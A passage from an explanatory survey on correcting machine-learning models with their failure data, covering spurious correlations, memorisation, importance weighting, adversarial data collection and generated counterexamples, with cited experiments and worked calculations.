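In a preliminary comparison, fine-tuning the model directly on the failures, again with a penalty for large changes, corrected more of the held-back failures than deleting bad examples and fine-tuning on the rest. But accuracy on the remaining test images, all of which the original model had classified correctly, was lower by 6% on MNIST and 21% on CIFAR-10. Combining the two methods gave the best balance between fixing failures and preserving correct answers.

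A repair can lower a model's overall accuracy even if it breaks only 6% of the cases the model used to get right. A model that was right 95% of the time would lose 5.7 percentage points, while correcting all of its earlier failures would gain only 5. Methods that edit a model's parameters directly are designed to limit this damage.

The faults in this comparison came from wrong labels, and deleting the mislabeled examples is a natural remedy. But with a spurious correlation, the labels are correct. If the failures were cows on sand and camels on grass, the examples that conflict with them would mostly be ordinary pictures of camels on sand and cows on grass. To balance the set of 10,000 photographs by deletion alone, a developer would have to discard 9,000 of them.

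Still, deleting good examples can help. In another experiment, Tanno and colleagues added random noise to 30% of the images in four classes. Their method mostly chose images from other classes to delete, and deleting those corrected more failures than deleting the noisy images. They suggest that the noise had left the four classes with fewer usable images, and that deleting images from the other classes restored the balance.

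### Data from people who try to defeat the model

Developers can pay people to look for failures instead of waiting for them. In adversarial data collection, workers write examples while a model answers them, trying to make it give wrong answers. The developers then train on those examples.

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a large randomised experiment. Workers wrote five questions about each short Wikipedia passage. The researchers randomly assigned each worker either to try to fool one of two language models, BERT or ELECTRA, or to write questions without a model. Everyone received the same base pay, and workers who faced a model earned 15 cents extra for each question that fooled it.

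The researchers built three sets of about 11,300 training questions each, using passages on which workers had fooled BERT. The first set contained only questions that fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of questions from workers who had tried to fool it, whether or not they succeeded. The third contained questions from workers who had not faced a model. All three sets had the same number of questions about any given passage. The table shows the percentage of BERT's answers that exactly matched the correct answer after the researchers added each set to its 23,100 original training questions.

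| Training questions | Questions that fooled BERT | Ordinary new questions | Original test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.0 | 32.5 | 73.3 |
| Original and questions that fooled BERT | 39.9 | 52.6 | 72.2 |
| Original and random sample of attempts | 38.1 | 62.6 | 72.5 |
| Original and ordinary new questions | 33.4 | 69.0 | 72.1 |

BERT initially scored zero on the test questions because they were chosen for its wrong answers. Training on similar failures raised its score to 39.9%. Training on ordinary new questions instead raised it to 33.4%, more than four fifths of the way, so most of the gain came from having more questions of the new kind. Training on failures also left BERT about 16 percentage points worse at ordinary new questions than training on the ordinary ones did.

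A model trained on a random sample of the attempts to fool BERT did almost as well on the questions that had fooled it as a model trained only on the successful attempts, and 10 points better on ordinary new questions. A developer who keeps only the failures may therefore lose useful variety. DAgger avoids this because it doesn't train on mistakes alone.

Kaushik and colleagues then tested their models on questions from other sources. Models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on adversarial questions from earlier research. For example, RoBERTa trained on questions that had fooled BERT beat RoBERTa trained on ordinary questions by 6 to 9 percentage points. But on 12 other question-answering datasets, models trained on adversarial questions typically did worse, and the pattern was similar when the researchers kept the original training data. The adversarial questions more often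 required reasoning about numbers, so the mix differed somewhat from what a model would normally face.

That experiment used one round of questions against a fixed model. Other projects have repeated the process, with people attacking each improved version. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) describes three rounds of 1,000 messages each, used to train a model to recognise offensive language. After each round, the researchers retrained the model on all the data collected so far. For comparison, they also collected 3,000 messages without a model to attack. These contained more words from a list of offensive words, so a model could have recognised more of them from a few obvious terms. According to Kaushik and colleagues, people found the models from the adversarial rounds harder to fool than those trained on the comparison messages.

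Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, collected 20 rounds of adversarial examples for natural language inference. They argue that one to three rounds correct only some types of error, while many rounds can cover much more of the task. Models trained on these examples made 26% fewer errors on a test set selected by experts than models trained on ordinary examples. The adversarial examples also had more varied wording and fewer accidental cues that gave away the label.

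These results are more favourable than those of Kaushik and colleagues, plausibly because they came from more rounds of data collection. Once a model has learned to handle one weakness, people have to find another, so the collected examples become more varied. But the two experiments used different tasks and tests, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of more rounds. Wallace and colleagues also drew their examples from a small set of paragraphs, so it is unclear how well the benefit would carry over to other text.

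### What separates the successes from the failures

Keeping the original training data seems to protect ordinary accuracy. When Ionescu trained BERT on all the old questions and the failures together, it lost only about one point on its original test. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on the failures alone, it scored 34.5% on that test instead of 72.2%. Fine-tuning without the old data did less harm in the experiments with added phrases such as "and false is not true", because those hard cases were ordinary sentence pairs with a few extra words and did not conflict with what the models had already learned.

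Including old data in retraining is not enough if the new data are narrow. After training on failures, BERT kept its score on the original test but did poorly on ordinary new questions. TaxiNet improved most clearly when its new training set covered every time of day and type of cloud, while the extra pictures of the crossing made it worse elsewhere. The long series of adversarial rounds may have succeeded because it produced more varied examples.

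Additional examples also have to contain information the model can use. An algorithm could calculate a good path for every obstacle the robot arm failed to avoid, and the network had the measurements it needed to learn that path. At the runway crossing, the most useful markings were hard to see, and the network improved but still could not follow the centreline reliably.

Success in fixing other kinds of fault is only weak evidence that retraining can remove a shortcut. The robot arm lacked examples near the edge of its working area, Tanno and colleagues dealt with wrong labels, and TaxiNet's trouble with shadows may also have been a gap in its data. The experiments by Liu, Gupta and their colleagues dealt with misleading cues more directly, with less reassuring results. Retraining closed the gap for negation when the test repeated the phrase used in training, but the model that read tables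 improved only slightly on new tables and became less accurate on ordinary ones.

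## How can a model learn the failures and keep the shortcut?

After retraining, a model may get every failure in its training set right and still make the same mistake on new cases. Training only reduces the loss on the training examples, and there is usually more than one way to do that. Suppose a developer adds 50 photographs of cows on sand. The network could learn to recognise a cow by its shape, or it could learn to recognise those 50 photographs, perhaps by a fence post in one and a cloud in another, and keep using the background for everything else.

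### Memorising the exceptions

A neural network can keep a shortcut and learn the counterexamples as exceptions. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) compares this to Ptolemy's theory that the Earth was at the centre of the universe. When a few planets seemed to move backwards, Ptolemy added smaller circles to their orbits instead of giving up the theory.

The team showed this with an artificial version of the cow and camel problem. Each example had one number for the animal, one for the background and a set of random numbers for irrelevant details of the picture. The background matched the animal in 90% of the training examples, and they made the background number larger so that a model would learn it first.

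They trained one model without the random details and one with them. Both began by relying on the background, which was enough to classify the aligned examples correctly. The first model could get the counterexamples right only by using the animal, so it shifted towards the animal and then did well on new counterexamples too. The second model used the random details to fit each counterexample separately. Once its training loss reached zero, training no longer pushed it to use the animal, and it failed on new counterexamples.

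Bayat and colleagues also prove that a linear model, which adds up weighted features, can classify all its training examples correctly but still classify new ones by their background. The proof assumes a very large training set and a background feature strong enough that the model learns it faster than any other feature.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows why the number of failures matters. Take a linear model that is right whenever its total score is positive. The core feature adds its weight $w_c$ to the score of every example. The cue adds its weight $w_s$ on aligned examples and subtracts it on failures. Each of the $k$ failures also has a feature of size $c$ that no other example shares, with its own weight $v_i$. The model has to give every training example a score of at least 1, using the smallest possible weights:

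$$\min\; w_c^2 + w_s^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_c + w_s \ge 1, \qquad w_c - w_s + c\,v_i \ge 1$$

The first condition covers the aligned examples and the second covers the failures. Requiring small weights is realistic because, if a linear model can fit all its training data, ordinary training with the usual classification loss gradually moves it towards the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1.

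At the minimum, both conditions hold exactly, so $w_c = 1 - w_s$ and $v_i = 2w_s/c$. Substituting these leaves a single unknown:

$$(1-w_s)^2 + w_s^2 + \frac{4k}{c^2}\,w_s^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w_s = \frac{1}{2 + 4k/c^2}$$

The table shows the results for $c = 10$.

| Failures in training | Weight on cue | Weight on core feature | Score on a failure from training | Part of that score from its unique feature | Score on a new failure |
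|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | – | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

With no failures, the core feature and the cue always agree, so the model divides the weight equally between them. With 10 failures, it fits all 10, but most of the score on each comes from the feature that only that example has. A new failure has no such feature, so it scores only 0.17. That is still on the right side of zero, but the model would get it wrong if the cue were one and a half times as strong as usual. After 100 failures, the cue would have to be more than five times as strong as usual to cause a mistake.

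Training favours memorising less as failures accumulate, because each failure needs its own weight, while a single weight on the core feature serves them all. Doubling $c$, the size of the unique features, quadruples the number of failures the model needs to reach the same weight on the cue. If $c$ is zero, the model cannot memorise, and a single failure is enough to reduce the weight on the cue to zero. This happened to the model without random details, which eventually relied on the animal.

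The value of $c$ here is arbitrary, so the table cannot predict how many failures a real network needs. It also assumes that the core feature is perfectly clear in every example, which makes the shortcut easier to remove than it often is in practice.

### Larger networks can memorise more

If memorising is part of the problem, networks with more room to memorise should do worse on counterexamples. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The networks had to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people in the training data were men. The researchers weighted the rare groups more heavily, so that all four combinations of hair colour and gender counted equally in training.

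The narrowest network could not fit all of its training data. It misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group and 25.6% of the worst test group. As the researchers widened the network, up to 96 times its original width, its training errors fell to zero and its average test accuracy improved, but its error on the worst test group rose to more than 60%. On Waterbirds, they trained a simple classifier on features from an existing network. The best small version misclassified 26.6% of the worst group, while versions large enough to fit all the training data misclassified at least 42.4%.

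A simulation helped show that the cue was responsible. When 90% of the training examples were aligned, large models got about 55% of the worst group wrong, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When the researchers replaced the cue with meaningless noise, a large model did best. Large models also did best when the training data had equal numbers of aligned examples and counterexamples.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training tends to produce whichever solution requires less memorising. A model that relies on the cue has to memorise the counterexamples, while one that relies on the core feature has to memorise the examples in which that feature is unclear. The background is misleading in 500 of the 10,000 photographs. A model that classifies by shape with 94% accuracy would get about 600 wrong, so relying on the background would leave it about 100 fewer to memorise.

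They prove a version of this for linear models. When only about one training example in 2,000 is a counterexample and the spurious cue is much clearer than the core feature, a model with enough extra features gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong. Without the extra features, a model can get less than a quarter of that group wrong on similar data.

The evidence for real image networks is less direct. The CelebA networks fitted the rare training examples perfectly and did badly on new ones, as they would if they had memorised the training examples. For Waterbirds, Bayat and colleagues estimated how much a network's prediction for each training image depended on having that image in the training set. The dependence was stronger for rare combinations, such as water birds on land. This is consistent with memorising but doesn't prove it, because with only 56 images of water birds on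 land, removing one could make a noticeable difference even if the network had learned something general from them.

Memorising can also be harmless. When Bayat and colleagues trained models to predict a number from data with noisy labels, one model learned the underlying relationship well and memorised only the leftover noise. When they strengthened the features unique to each example, the model relied on those and learned only part of the relationship. Whether memorising does harm therefore depends partly on how much easier it is than learning the core feature.

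### Geometric and statistical skew

Networks sometimes rely on spurious cues because the core feature is imperfect, but they also do so when the core feature is enough to classify every example. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) attribute this second case to two kinds of imbalance in the data, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

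Geometric skew arises because a model needs larger weights to separate more examples. The researchers observed this with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and suspect that larger collections contain more difficult examples. A model may therefore need large weights to classify all 10,000 animal photographs by shape, but only small ones to classify the 500 counterexamples. It can keep its weights smaller overall by using the background for the aligned photographs and giving shape just enough weight to classify the counterexamples.

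If $r$ is the size of the weights needed for the counterexamples alone, divided by the size needed for the whole set, then for a linear model with a two-valued cue

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If $r$ is 0.04, the weight on the cue is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue would lower an example's score by at least 1.2, so an example that had just reached the required score of 1 would fall below zero and be misclassified. If $r$ is 0.9, the weight on the cue is at most 0.11 and reversing it has little effect. This kind of imbalance can arise even if the model doesn't recognise individual photographs. The model may use the animal's shape in the failures, but only as much as it needs to fit them. A log full of easy cases, such as large cows in plain view, might therefore do little to weaken the shortcut.

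Statistical skew comes from the proportions of the data and the limited length of training. At the start, all examples have about the same loss, so they affect the weights equally. If 95% are aligned, they push the cue's weight up by 0.95 while the counterexamples push it down by 0.05. The net push is 0.9, almost as much as the core feature gets. Later training can correct this, but only slowly, because the losses are small by then and produce small adjustments. For linear models, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the cue's influence relative to the core feature shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. At that rate, halving the cue's relative influence from its level at 1,000 steps would take about a million steps.

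They then isolated this effect in neural networks. Their first training set had two copies of each image, one with the cue pointing to the right answer and one with it pointing to a wrong answer. For the second, they duplicated the images whose cue pointed to the right answer until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. Duplicating images doesn't make them harder to separate, so it adds no geometric skew. Networks trained on the second set relied more on the cue than those trained on the first, both for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10.

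This is good evidence that proportions alone can matter in a neural network, although the networks were small and the researchers added the cues themselves. The evidence for geometric skew in networks is weaker, because the team's proof covers only linear models. They did observe failures that fit the explanation, such as a drop of at least 10 percentage points in CIFAR-10 accuracy when the colour of an added line no longer matched the class.

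### Why extra weight can stop mattering

A developer with only a few failures might make each one count more, for example by multiplying its loss by 100. This has the same effect on the average loss as adding 99 copies of the failure. In the worked example, however, the copies would not change the solution, because each would add a condition that the model already has to satisfy. A hundred different failures reduce the weight on the cue to 0.17, while ten failures copied ten times leave it at 0.42.

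Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found something similar in neural networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using class weights that ranged from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the class weights clearly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relationship. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, which was similar to the 78% agreement among models with the same class weights but different random starting points.

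The usual classification loss helps to explain this. Once an example has a high score $m$ for the right answer, its loss is close to $e^{-m}$. Multiplying that by 256 gives

$$256\,e^{-m} \approx e^{-(m-5.5)}$$

so the extra weight has the same effect as lowering the example's score by 5.5. When typical scores are around 6, this makes a large difference. But a network that already gets everything right can keep lowering its loss by making its scores larger, and by the time they reach 600, a difference of 5.5 hardly matters. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal account of the effect, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, reports results generally consistent with the original.

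Adjusting the example weights during training may not help either. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, study a broad class of methods that includes both fixed weights and weights that rise for whichever group has the highest loss, starting with linear models that predict a number and have more parameters than training examples. Each training step moves the parameters by some combination of the training inputs. Only one of the parameter settings reachable this way fits every example exactly, so every weighting that achieves a perfect fit produces the same model.

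The paper illustrates this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, training with fixed weights on the examples and training with changing weights all produced the same final model. The paper also proves that extremely wide neural networks behave in nearly the same way. The final model depends on the training examples and the starting point, so adding new failures can change it even where putting extra weight on the old ones cannot.

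#### When weighting does work

Weights matter as long as the model cannot fit every training example, because they influence which examples it gets wrong. This may be why the narrow CelebA network did much better on its worst group than the wide ones. Stopping training early can also preserve the effect. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, but Byrd and Lipton found that models with the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. Extra weight on the failures may therefore still make a difference in a short fine-tuning run.

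Another option is L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. It stops the scores from growing without limit, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not limit the scores and did not help. Byrd and Lipton also found that the weights kept some influence in a network with batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals, but they could not explain why.

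The penalty must be strong enough that the model fits its training data noticeably worse. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a very wide network's training loss still falls below a small value $\epsilon$, its outputs differ from those of ordinary training by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. In their experiment with six digits, a weak penalty did not change the final result, but one 100 times as strong did. A developer who wants weighting to work may therefore have to accept lower accuracy on the training data, and has no obvious rule for choosing the penalty's strength.

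Extra weight should also counteract statistical skew. If each counterexample counts 19 times as much as an aligned example, the early updates to the model's reliance on the cue cancel out. Weighting cannot remove geometric skew this way, because the model still has to separate the same examples. Removing aligned examples leaves fewer to separate. In the CelebA experiment, a large network trained on a balanced subset with 3.4% of the data misclassified only 15.1% of the worst group.

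It is fairly well established that the effect of weights fades in ordinary image networks and in BERT, but Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, such as cats and dogs, rather than counterexamples to a cue. The CelebA results are closer to the problem of failure data. The proofs apply only to linear models or extremely wide networks after very long training. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can help on some easy tasks, but they cite comparisons on real applications in which weighting methods did not significantly outperform ordinary training.

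### Covering an old rule without erasing it

A model may also stop using its shortcut but keep the internal mechanism for it. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked inside small language models and found that fine-tuning often left an existing ability intact and added a small adjustment on top, which they call a "wrapper".

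In their main experiment, they trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on artificial strings of letters. Among other tasks, it learned to count how often a letter such as "a" appeared. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained one more "b" than "a", so the model could answer correctly by counting the "a"s and adding one.

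If the model had seldom practised counting "b" before, it usually learned this shortcut and did well only on strings where the pattern held. It still had the ability to count "a", though it seemed to have lost it. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of its performance on counting "a" but made it worse at the new task. The number of "a"s could also be read from the network's internal signals.

Further training quickly restored the ability. The team fine-tuned the model for 10,000 steps and then trained it to count "a" again. If the model had been trained to count "b" often enough before fine-tuning, it recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. If it had rarely been trained to do so, recovery took about 3,000. A comparison model that had originally learned to count "b" instead of "a" needed about 4,500 steps to learn to count "a", and learned only with a larger step size.

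The researchers found a similar pattern in models that write short children's stories. They trained models to include features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. After one version of this fine-tuning, 12% of a model's stories still had a twist, the same share as for a comparison model that had never seen stories with twists. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories had one, compared with 31% of the comparison model's.

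Such a wrapper could explain why one of the language models that Liu, Schwartz and Smith fine-tuned needed so few examples to handle an added phrase, but they did not examine the model's internal workings.

The evidence for masking comes from small models and mostly artificial tasks. In some cases, larger training steps changed the models more deeply, so fine-tuning does not always leave old abilities intact. The abilities that returned were ones the models had learned in their original training, such as counting a letter or writing a twist. Jain and colleagues did not test whether a shortcut comes back after it has been corrected with failure data.

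There is still reason to expect that the shortcut could return. The models regained their old abilities when they trained on data for which those abilities were useful, and shortcuts are useful on ordinary field data. If 95% of new photographs show animals on their usual backgrounds, routine retraining on them would reward the grass rule again. A developer who has repaired a model should therefore test it on new counterexamples after every later update, including updates unrelated to the original fault.

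## How many counterexamples are needed, and of what kind?

If a developer adds 1,000 failures to the 10,000 photographs of cows and camels, the background still predicts the right answer in 9,500 of 11,000 cases, or 86%. To balance the data fully, the developer would have to add 9,000 failures instead of 1,000, or give each of the original 500 counterexamples a weight of 19. But a model can stop relying on the background long before the data are balanced, because the animal's shape only has to be stronger evidence than the background.

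### When shape outweighs background

In the original set, the background favours one animal by 19 to 1. Adding $k$ failures, split evenly between cows on sand and camels on grass, changes these odds to 9,500 to $500+k$. If the model reads shape correctly with probability $a$, the shape favours one animal by $a$ to $1-a$. When the two disagree, a model that weighs the evidence correctly goes by the shape if

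$$\frac{a}{1-a} > \frac{9500}{500+k}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad k > \frac{9500\,(1-a)}{a} - 500$$

| How often the model reads shape correctly | Odds from shape | Failures needed |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 32 to 1 | 0 |
| 94% | 16 to 1 | 107 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 556 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1,876 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 5,834 |

About a hundred failures could be enough for a model that recognizes shape well, while one that recognizes it poorly needs thousands. The calculation assumes that shape is as clear in the failures as in the other photographs and that the model doesn't memorize the failures. If it did, it would need more of them.

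Switching from background to shape lowers the model's average accuracy. When it relies on the background, it classifies 95% of ordinary field photographs correctly. After the switch, it is right only when it identifies the shape correctly, which happens 94% of the time in the second row of the table and 80% in the fourth. A developer who judges the new version by average accuracy might therefore reject a successful repair.

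### Failures alone reward the opposite rule

If a model always follows the background, its failure log contains only counterexamples, so the rule "grass means camel, sand means cow" classifies every photograph in the log correctly without using shape. A model fine-tuned on the log alone could learn this rule, and it would then misclassify 95% of ordinary field photographs.

Mixing in ordinary photographs in the right proportion prevents this. Of every 20 ordinary photographs, 19 support the old rule and 1 contradicts it, so it takes 18 failures to balance them. A developer with 1,000 failures would need about 1,111 ordinary photographs. The model would keep the old association if there were many more than that, and learn the reversed one if there were many fewer.

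Few real models follow a cue all the time. Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of aligned examples and 40% of counterexamples. Among 10,000 field photographs, 500 of them counterexamples, it makes 95 mistakes on aligned examples and 200 on counterexamples, so the cue is misleading in 68% of the failures. Reversing the cue still predicts the labels in this failure log better than guessing, but the developer needs fewer ordinary photographs to balance the log than if the model always followed the cue. The developer can work out the right proportion of ordinary photographs to failures only after identifying the cue.

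### Correcting an error the experimenters knew about

Zhang and colleagues, whose X-ray and car experiments appeared earlier, also tested how much new evidence it takes to correct a known error. Their first test simulated automated scientific discovery. A program searched a five-dimensional space for the highest-value candidates, using a statistical model that it updated after each round. After 332 observations, the model still ranked a broad region with an average value of about 0.67 above a narrow, remote one that averaged about 0.73.

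The researchers then added a few true values and refitted the model. Five observations from around the better region corrected the ranking in all 19 runs, and one such observation corrected it in 13. Neither five nor ten observations from random places corrected it in any run. In a matching simulation where the model's ranking was already right, none of these additions reversed it.

This error came from a gap in the data, not a spurious correlation. Random points did so badly partly because they seldom land in a small region. If the region filled 1% of the space, ten random points would all miss it about 90% of the time. The correction was also narrow, since the model's prediction error elsewhere did not improve as the ranking did.

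The second test did involve a shortcut, which a CIFAR-10 network had learned from the faint patch on its training pictures of cars. The team measured the network's shortcut sensitivity, the share of predictions that change when only the cue is added or removed. Adding the patch to 9,000 test pictures of things other than cars changed 33.5% of the predictions, compared with 1.2% before the network had seen the patch.

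To correct the network, they trained it on small sets of new examples. About half of each set showed other objects with the patch, correctly labeled, and the rest showed cars without the patch. One comparison used the same pictures without the patch, and another used a random sample. Every update also included 5,000 ordinary pictures in each of its five passes. The table gives the shortcut sensitivity after each update, compared with 0.335 before.

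| New examples | With patched counterexamples | Same pictures, no patch | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.198 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
| 50 | 0.101 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| 200 | 0.058 | 0.257 | 0.254 |

Sensitivity fell by 0.234 with 50 examples, only about 25 of which had the patch, compared with 0.087 when the same pictures had no patch. Accuracy on cars rose from 48.3% to 80.5% after the update with counterexamples. The improvement in the two comparisons hardly depended on the number of new examples, so it probably came from the ordinary pictures or the extra training. Even with 200 new examples, sensitivity stayed well above the original network's 0.012.

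Twenty-five counterexamples is a small number for such a large effect. One likely reason is that the network had trained on cars without the patch for 30 passes before the shortcut appeared, so it had already learned a good way of recognising cars and could return to it. A deployed model, by contrast, has often had its shortcut from the start. If the ordinary pictures in the update contained no patches, the counterexamples may also have had little evidence for the shortcut to outweigh.

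In that case, however, the patch would have appeared only on things that were not cars, which rewards the reversed rule "a patch means it is not a car". The sensitivity test would not detect this rule because it used only pictures of other things, but a test on cars with the patch would.

In both experiments, the researchers knew the error beforehand. They knew which two regions to compare and could look up the true values, and they had added the patch themselves. They present the results as evidence that targeted examples can correct a known error, not as a way to find unknown ones.

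### How easily a network can read the core feature

Experiments with language models support the pattern in the cow and camel calculation. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) found that adding counterexamples helps less when the core feature is harder for the model to extract. The counterexamples often made results worse before they made them better. When they made up about 1% of the training data or less, models tended to switch to a new superficial feature instead of the core one.

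The counterexamples had no effect when the core feature almost never occurred without the cue in training. For the animal classifier, this suggests that the balance between kinds of counterexample matters. If nearly every cow in the training set stands on grass, a log full of camels on grass contains examples where grass is misleading but no cows without grass, so the developer would also need images of cows on sand.

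According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Lovering and colleagues (2021) could predict how much a feature influences a model's decisions from both how easy it is to extract after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it. Pretraining is the general training that a language model receives before developers fine-tune it for a task. A developer who starts from a better pretrained network may therefore need fewer failure examples.

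A network can also represent a feature without using it. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) trained versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, then fine-tuned them on simple classification tasks. Versions with little pretraining could learn grammatical features when nothing else predicted the answer, but they strongly preferred a surface feature, such as whether "the" came before "a", when it predicted the answer equally well. More pretraining mainly helped the models learn which features matter. So even if a network can recognise the core feature, a handful of counterexamples may not make the network rely on it.

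### Moving the coin

Agents that learn by trial and error have the same problem. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. The coin is normally at the right end, so running to the end earns the same reward as looking for the coin.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. The researchers then placed the coin randomly in every test level and counted how often each agent missed it and ran to the end. The larger the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin, the less often this happened.

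The variety of coin positions matters as well as the number of moved coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent with ordinary training typically ignored a coin in the middle of a level. An agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere, even though it had never seen one earlier in the level. Moving the coin a short distance may have been enough because running to the end no longer guaranteed a reward.

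However, counting the coins an agent collects can hide the fault. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end still collected a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. The paper notes that the agent may have just picked up coins on its way to the right.

These agents trained on varied levels from the start, so the results don't show how many levels with a moved coin it would take to correct an agent that had already learned to run to the end. A developer with a deployed model faces that problem.

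### Searching for similar images

A developer with too few failures can use them to find more examples. Singla, Chegini and colleagues tested this in *Data-Centric Debugging* (2022) on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They chose 160 classes that image classifiers often get wrong and gathered about 950,000 photographs by searching the photo site Flickr for the class names. Some photographs did not match the search term, so their labels were unreliable.

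The team then took 1,031 photographs that one network had misclassified. For each, they selected 46 similar photographs from the search results for the correct class, 47,426 in all. They measured similarity by comparing internal features from another network, DINO. They trained a new network on ImageNet and the selected photographs, and tested it on 719 other failures of the original network.

| Photographs added to ImageNet | Accuracy on held-back failures | Accuracy on ordinary test images of the 160 classes |
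|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 62.9% |
| 47,426 similar to failures | 29.6% | 64.6% |
| 47,426 random ones from the same classes | 20.2% | 63.9% |
| All 952,022 | 23.1% | 49.2% |

The similar photographs did better than twenty times as many unselected ones, and they did not reduce ordinary accuracy. But random photographs from the same classes produced about two thirds of the gain. Some of the gain might have occurred without any new photographs, because a second network trained on the same data would probably get some of the first one's mistakes right. Comparing similar photographs with random ones is fairer, and by that comparison the benefit of the search was about 9 percentage points.

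A similarity search can also return the wrong kind of picture. When Singla and colleagues searched by similarity alone for matches to a misclassified king snake, they got pictures without a king snake. Restricting the search to the correct class avoids this, but a search based on a picture of a cow on a beach might still return cows on grass. On a separate collection with labels for both object and setting, the nearest matches shared the original picture's object much more often than its setting. DINO was better at matching both than the other networks they tried. Pictures collected to correct a spurious correlation need the unusual setting, so a developer should check that the search results include it.

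### Generating images from a description

Generating new pictures gives the developer more control over the setting. Chegini and Feizi (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, did this in four steps:

1. They asked ChatGPT for backgrounds in which each ImageNet class seldom appears. For a sea lion, its suggestions included deserts and caves.
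2. For each failure, they used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to pick the background from this list that fitted best.
3. They used an image generator to make new pictures of the object with the backgrounds that came up most often.
4. They refitted only the network's last layer on ordinary and generated pictures, giving the generated ones half the usual weight.

For ResNet-50, a common network, accuracy on held-back failures rose from 0% to 27.2%, while accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at about 76%. Accuracy on the failures rose to only 10.7% when the pictures were generated from the class name alone, without a description of the background, so the description seems to have helped considerably.

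Chegini and Feizi's results don't establish their conclusion that wrong associations with backgrounds cause more than about 21% of the models' errors. CLIP had to choose from a list of uncommon backgrounds, so it assigned one to every failure, including those with other causes. Pictures made from the class name corrected some of the same failures, and for several networks, such as DenseNet-121, the total gain was below 21%. The experiment also didn't test whether the networks relied less on backgrounds afterwards.

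One set of generated images can help several models, because networks of similar design tend to fail on the same images. When the researchers used one ResNet's failures to repair the others in its family, ResNet-50 correctly classified 21.1% of its held-out failures. This could help a developer whose newest model has not yet produced many failures.

In both experiments, about 70% or more of the held-back failures remained. Developers can also create counterexamples by editing existing ones, although edited pairs of texts sometimes make a model rely more on other cues.

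### Learning which failures to use

Some failures may be more useful for retraining than others. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, developed a program that learns which ones to use. A language model writes new sentence pairs for natural language inference, and the program keeps those that the classifier gets wrong if three other language models all agree on the right answer. It then groups similar failures, and a small network chooses which groups to use for retraining. After each round, the network receives a reward that increases with improvement on difficult validation data and decreases with any drop in performance on ordinary data and with the amount of data used.

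The classifier was a version of RoBERTa trained on SNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs. Its accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.6% on SNLI and from 54.7% to 72.0% on MultiNLI, which draws on more varied texts. Choosing groups at random gave 89.7% on SNLI and 66.2% on MultiNLI, while choosing the groups with the highest loss gave 91.0% and 69.7%. Random choice therefore achieved about two thirds of the gain on MultiNLI, much like the random photographs in the image search.

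The size of these gains is uncertain. The paper gives MultiNLI scores of both 50.0% and 68.4% for the same classifier after training on paraphrased sentences, so the advantage over paraphrasing could be 22 points or fewer than 4. The generated sentences were also about twice as long as those in SNLI. A classifier could learn to rely less on shortcuts for long sentences but keep using them for short ones, and accuracy alone would not rule this out.

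#### Do failures push against the shortcut?

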